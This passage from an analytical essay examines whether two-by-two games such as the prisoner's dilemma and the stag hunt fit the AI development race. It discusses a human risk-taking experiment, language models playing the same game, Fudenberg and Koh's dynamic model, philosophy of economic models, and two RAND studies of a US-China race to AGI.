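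Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The 13% threshold mentioned earlier, above which mutual safety is better over the whole race, is the maximum risk p at which two totals are equal. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each (50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds), and two who are always unsafe expect 68(1 − p) each. If one player is always unsafe and the other is always safe, the unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the safe player expects 5.4.

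| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game between the two fixed plans | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

This table leaves out players who react to their rival's moves, which is why two safe players appear able to trust each other at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who opens with one unsafe move and then copies a rival who is always safe finishes half a step ahead. That player faces a 10% risk of a setback and expects about 99 points instead of 59. The researchers found that always being safe is never an equilibrium once players can use plans like this.

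At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium found was for both players to start safe and then copy each other. A copier who meets an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so avoids the setback. Over nine rounds, the copier loses the race but collects 16.6 points, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8.

### How people departed from the predictions

The participants behaved very differently from the model. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a version in which players reliably copy success predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People chose unsafely much less often than this at the two lower levels and far more often at the highest. The model fits their behavior best when payoffs hardly affect what players copy. In that version, a player who compares payoffs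 with someone earning 50 points more switches to that person's plan only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results supported none of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants at 90% were no safer than those at 60%, and people who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task did not take more risks in the race. The difference between the 10% group and the other two was statistically significant, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the others had played.

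The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two reckless players will seem to copy each other. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for such differences, the link is less than half as strong as in their main analysis and just misses statistical significance.

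The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After both had been unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers chose all these analyses after their predictions had failed, so the findings need retesting on new players.

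### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published a comparison of these participants with seven AI language models playing the same game. In the first five rounds, the people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

People and GPT-5.4-nano had similar averages but played differently. A computer sorted all the races by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, making unsafe moves in almost every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

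A model playing the game may not understand it. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the players' positions only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models in the comparison, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about the method.

Instructions also strongly affected how the models played. A sentence describing a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than a cautious person raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants' own measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their play. Someone who used language models to simulate a race between Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore get almost any answer by choosing how to describe the two chief executives.

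### From players to companies

The human results are evidence against assuming that people in a race calculate their payoffs and act on them. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose unsafe expect 6.8 points each and two who always choose safe expect 59 each, yet more than half of all choices were unsafe. Some participants may have misunderstood the risk, and others may simply have wanted to win. Those who wanted to win could still be rational, but the points don't measure what they valued.

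Companies might do better. They have months to decide and can hire people to do the calculations, whereas the participants had two minutes a round and played for a prize worth £2. But a chief executive can also want to win for its own sake, and a company may act less consistently than one person.

The experiment's risk also differs from the danger people fear from AI. A setback hurt only a player who had won or tied, so falling behind protected players from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a catastrophe ruins both companies, whichever is ahead. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to commercial risks, such as a faulty product that ruins the company selling it. And since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition made them less safe than they would have been alone.

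The tendency to follow a rival is the result most likely to hold outside the experiment, because researchers have seen it in many other repeated games. It could encourage or undermine restraint, so early moves could matter a great deal. In the experiment, players who made unsafe choices in the first round were somewhat more likely to make them later.

### A whole race in one table

Defenders of the two-by-two game can reply that a table doesn't have to describe a single month. Its two actions can be plans for the whole competition, including how to respond to the other company. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a company could choose between racing from the start and pacing until it sees its rival race. With the earlier example and a constant hazard of 0.9, their assumptions give these payoffs:

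| Deployment lag | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.284 |
| 1.0 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.258 |

The companies are in a stag hunt when the lag is short and a prisoner's dilemma when it is long, even though the technology, the danger and the customers are the same. The table captures this effect of secrecy very well. A negotiator could use the result, because shortening the lag would do more for a slowdown than asking the companies to trust each other.

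But the analyst has to choose the right two plans, and usually needs the larger model to find them. A table with only racing forever and pacing forever leaves out the threat that makes pacing stable. A table with only always-safe and always-unsafe play, like the one for the experiment, leaves out the plan of cheating once at the start and then playing safe. An AI company might follow that plan by finishing one large training run just before a joint slowdown begins.

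## What two-by-two models still explain

Every assumption behind the two-by-two table is at least partly false for real AI companies. The table can still be useful, because people often learn from models they know to be false.

### Learning from a false model

In 1978 the economist Thomas Schelling described a model city made of coins on a board of 64 squares. Pennies and dimes represent people from two groups. A person might be content if at least a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. The reader moves the coin of each discontented person to the nearest empty square where that person would be content, and continues until no coin needs to move. The pennies and dimes tend to end up in sharply separate areas, although everyone would have been content in a mixed one. The board is much simpler than a real city, but the model shows that a city could become segregated without strong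 prejudice or government policy.

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation can support any conclusion about real cities, when it shows only what happens on the board. Using triangles instead of squares might show that the result doesn't depend on the shape of the board, but this only compares one model with another. To apply the result to a real city, the reader has to judge that the city and the model are alike in the ways that matter. Sugden thinks we can be more confident in that judgement if the model describes a world that could have been real. It is easy to believe that two AI companies each fear the other's lead, but harder to believe that they make a single, permanent choice without ever seeing what the other does.

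*Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian, 1978) distinguishes approximations, which distort reality as little as they can, from caricatures, which distort it on purpose to bring out one feature. The economist Michael Spence used a caricature to study whether people go to college partly to prove their ability to employers. He began with a model in which college teaches nothing useful. He didn't believe this, but it let him study the effect of proving one's ability separately from everything else.

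The two-by-two game is also a caricature. It leaves out almost everything about two companies except that each one's result depends on what the other does. Gibbard and Varian would trust its conclusions more if a different caricature of the same situation led to the same ones. In a reply published with their article, Russell Dancy wrote that critics of economic models object only to fictional models, not to selective ones. A table that leaves out investors is selective, but it comes closer to fiction if it puts T above R without evidence.

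The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein compares models to fables. The story of the boy who cried wolf has a useful moral about false alarms, but nobody could use it to find out whether a particular alarm is false. *Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2011) similarly suggests that economists learn from models partly by collecting cases to compare with new problems. On this view, someone who knows only the prisoner's dilemma is badly prepared, because she has only one case to compare with each new problem.

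Scholars of international relations have had a similar argument about games between states. Duncan Snidal defended such games in "The Game Theory of International Politics" (World Politics, 1985) as a way to deduce consequences from stated assumptions, which a loose comparison between a crisis and a game of chicken doesn't allow. Robert Jervis objected in "Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation" (World Politics, 1988) that this approach takes the players' preferences as given. If the hard part is finding out why a state ranks the outcomes as it does, most of the explaining has to be done before anyone can set up the game.

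Jervis's objection applies strongly to AI companies, since people mostly disagree about the ranking: how likely a catastrophe is, how long a lead lasts and what investors will tolerate. But by writing down a table, they can at least see which part of the ranking they disagree about.

### Bad outcomes without bad motives

In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies race even though they understand their position, wish each other no harm and would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Schelling wrote that very simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that", and this one discredits the claim that reckless or greedy people must be running a dangerous race. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma because of the market they compete in, replacing their chief executives won't end the race, because the new ones will face the same payoffs.

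However, this proves only that a race can happen without bad motives. A chief executive who loves to win, or who ignores the danger to people outside the company, may have a higher T than her successor would. Companies also have a reason to blame competition even when it isn't the cause, because "competition forced us" is a better excuse than "we wanted to win".

### Enforcement or assurance

If two companies race, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt where neither trusts the other. Which game it is may not matter for predicting what the companies will do next month, but it matters for changing what they do. Gibbard and Varian make a similar point against Milton Friedman's view that only a theory's predictions matter. Economists often use models to work out what would happen in new conditions, and they can trust the answer only if the model's assumptions are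 close enough to the truth to make its conclusions accurate.

The type of remedy depends on two comparisons.

| | P above S | S above P |
|---|---|---|
| T above R | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock: enforcement | Chicken: enforcement, or a way to settle who gives way |
| R above T | Stag hunt: assurance | Harmony: no remedy needed |

Enforcement, such as a fine for racing, changes the payoffs, while assurance, such as inspections, changes only what each company believes about its rival. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 2 by racing, so inspectors who can only report what they find won't stop it from racing in a single round. In a stag hunt, they might be enough. In deadlock, the companies would resist enforcement because both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

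*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists changes that make cooperation more likely in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table's letters, these are a higher S, a lower T, a higher R, a lower P and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. It helps to keep the comparisons separate because these changes have different effects in a single round. Lowering T or raising R can make restraint the best reply to restraint, while raising S or lowering P affects only how a company responds to a rival that races.

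Suppose a government compensates any company that slows down alone, which raises S from 0 to 1.5. If nothing else changes, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken, so one company takes the compensation and the other races. Warnings that mutual racing is more dangerous than people think could have the same effect by lowering P. Making companies more confident that their rival will slow down helps in a stag hunt and makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In chicken it makes racing more likely, because a company that expects its rival to slow down will race.

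An official who can't tell whether two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt might choose enforcement, because a large enough penalty on racing produces restraint in both games, while assurance works only in the stag hunt. But enforcement is harder to arrange, because somebody needs the legal power to punish a company.

The difference between assurance and enforcement is less clear when companies choose repeatedly. If an evaluator reports that one company is racing and its rival responds by racing too, the evaluator's reports make enforcement possible as well as assurance, even though the evaluator cannot fine anyone.

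### Bringing out hidden assumptions

When a chief executive says "we can't slow down because our rivals won't", she could be describing either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. She has claimed only that her rivals will race and that her company would rather race too (P) than slow down alone (S), which can be true in both games.

A listener could find out which game a lab leader has in mind by asking whether she would slow down if she could see that her rivals had. If she would, she ranks R (everyone slows down) above T (she races while the others slow down), and she needs assurance that her rivals will slow down. If she wouldn't, the listener could ask whether she would rather have everyone slow down, which indicates a prisoner's dilemma, or everyone race, which indicates deadlock. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, which, taken at face value, was a claim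 to prefer R to T.

In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, Aydinonat proposes treating economic models as arguments. A two-by-two table works well as an argument because a critic can point to the exact comparison she doubts. Using one, two people who both say that AI companies are "trapped in a race" may discover that only one of them thinks the companies would keep racing even if they trusted each other.

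The answers may not be honest, though, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains if its rivals trust it to hold back. And if both people take it for granted that each company has a single will and only two policies, filling in the payoffs won't make them notice, because those assumptions are built into the table.

### The same race in a richer model

Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies adjust their speed as they watch each other, is a good test of whether the table's results hold in a different simplified model. In the earlier example, low hazard (below 0.5) led to racing, high hazard (above 1.0) led to pacing, and the middle range allowed either. Fudenberg and Koh don't match these ranges to two-by-two games, so the match below is an interpretation of their results.

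Suppose first that the companies can't respond to each other. They start level at the safety threshold, and each must either race forever or pace forever. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions give these payoffs:

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma |
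| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

The game changes at hazards of exactly 0.5 and 1.0, the same cutoffs as in the full model. Once companies can respond to each other, the game at low hazard still resembles deadlock, because both companies gain more when both race than when both pace. But in the middle range it now resembles a stag hunt, because a company that starts to race soon faces a racing rival and can't collect the payoff T for long. The prisoner's dilemma returns in this range if new capabilities stay hidden for too long, as the earlier example with deployment lags showed.

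High hazard resembles harmony, since a leader at the safety threshold does better to pace for a while than to race at once, even if its rival will never slow down. This is the loosest match, however, because the danger in the model depends only on the more capable company. If two companies are level and one is certain to race, the other would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the danger. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that when companies see each other's progress late, mutual racing from a level start is still an equilibrium at any hazard. For level companies, even the most dangerous range partly resembles a stag hunt.

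The comparison between R and P still matters after the change of model. If the danger is low enough, both companies prefer mutual racing, so more trust won't slow them down. At higher levels they prefer mutual pacing, and the difficulty is reaching it. Fudenberg and Koh show that this comparison also determines whether a grim trigger can sustain pacing under a much more general profit formula, as long as the hazard stays below a certain ceiling.

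In the middle range, however, an analyst who used the table with fixed plans would find a prisoner's dilemma and recommend enforcement, when faster disclosure of new capabilities might be enough. The table also leaves out patience. If the hazard grows as companies get further ahead of safety, patient companies are more willing to pace, because they care more about the dangers that come late in a race.

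The payoff S can also make a pause look worse than it is. A catastrophe would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has an incentive to avoid one, which gives some protection to a company that pauses. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, this incentive limits the chance of a catastrophe by any given date in every equilibrium of their model.

As Sugden would point out, this is still a comparison between models. Both models assume that there are two companies, that each acts as a single decision-maker, and that a catastrophe would ruin them both, so the models' agreement is no evidence for these assumptions.

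### RAND's two studies

Two RAND studies, one by Abraham and colleagues and one by Root, use the prisoner's dilemma to study the race to AGI. The players in both are states, not companies.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. The payoffs are therefore:

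- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting the cost, c. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2.

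| Cost of the extra danger, c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The study's title names only the prisoner's dilemma, but its main result is the condition that separates the two games. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even if the United States and China agree that the risks outweigh the benefits of being first, they could cooperate only if each can verify what the other is doing (assurance, in the terms used above).

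Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Suppose that c is 1 and that in each round before AGI a country earns 1 if both keep to the baseline, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. With these illustrative numbers, their formula implies that if both countries follow a grim trigger, mutual restraint can last when the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one half. Above that, the countries are too likely to run out of rounds for the threat of retaliation to work.

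They acknowledge leaving out private information, unequal payoffs, more than two players and the possibility that it is better to come second. They also note that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. That possibility affects a result in their appendix, which finds that chicken could arise only in conditions they consider unrealistic, such as acceleration that makes the world safer. The result depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If c is 1 when one accelerates and 4 when both do, T, R, P and S become 7, 6, 2 and 3, and the game is chicken.

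In a single round of Root's model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

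The two studies disagree about repetition, which can sustain cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but increases competition in Root's. The claim that repeated play will solve the problem therefore depends on the details of the model. Both studies, and the LessWrong post that rejects the prisoner's dilemma, find that a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible. But this conclusion isn't completely robust either, since it fails in Tan's model, where somebody is about to deploy AGI whatever happens.

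Neither study applies directly to companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government sets priorities and its companies follow them. A country that comes second can still use AGI throughout its economy, but a company that comes second may have lost its customers, so B is probably lower for a company. A company may also leave harm to the public out of c. If B fell from 2 to 0 in the example, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 2 to 2.5. At a cost of 2.2, two countries would then be in a stag hunt, while two companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The actions in Root's study also differ for companies, because a company that sabotaged its rival's data centre would be committing a crime.

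### Tests for responsible use

Before relying on a two-by-two table, an analyst should name the players. The United States, OpenAI and Sam Altman may rank the same outcomes differently, and only some of them can carry out the choice in the table. An executive who cites a study of two countries to explain why her company can't slow down first needs to work out the company's payoffs.

The analyst should also give evidence for each comparison in the ranking. To show that T is above R, she could look at what a company did after a rival slowed down, or what its managers said privately about a joint pause. The fact that companies are racing isn't enough. For P and S, she could look at how many customers and researchers companies lost after falling behind. To compare R and P, she needs to know how dangerous the company's leaders think mutual racing is.

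The next step is to state the threshold at which the ranking changes, which is a cost of 2 in the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model. A reader who thinks the cost is between 1.5 and 3 can then see that it is still uncertain which game the countries are playing. An analyst who says only that they are in a prisoner's dilemma hides that uncertainty, even if her best estimate is right.

Finally, the analyst should check whether her conclusion holds when the players can choose degrees of restraint and act more than once. When c is 3, the two countries are in a stag hunt, and neither gains by switching fully to the accelerated path while the other stays at the baseline. But suppose a country can go only part of the way. Its chance of being first rises in proportion to its extra speed, and the loss from added danger is proportional to the square of the faster country's extra speed. A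 country that goes a third of the way while the other stays at the baseline then gains about 0.67 from its better chance of being first and loses 0.33 from the added danger. Mutual restraint looked stable in the table, but each country would now gain by speeding up a little. Besides assurance, an agreement between them would need either some enforcement or enough future rounds for each to punish the other's small violations.
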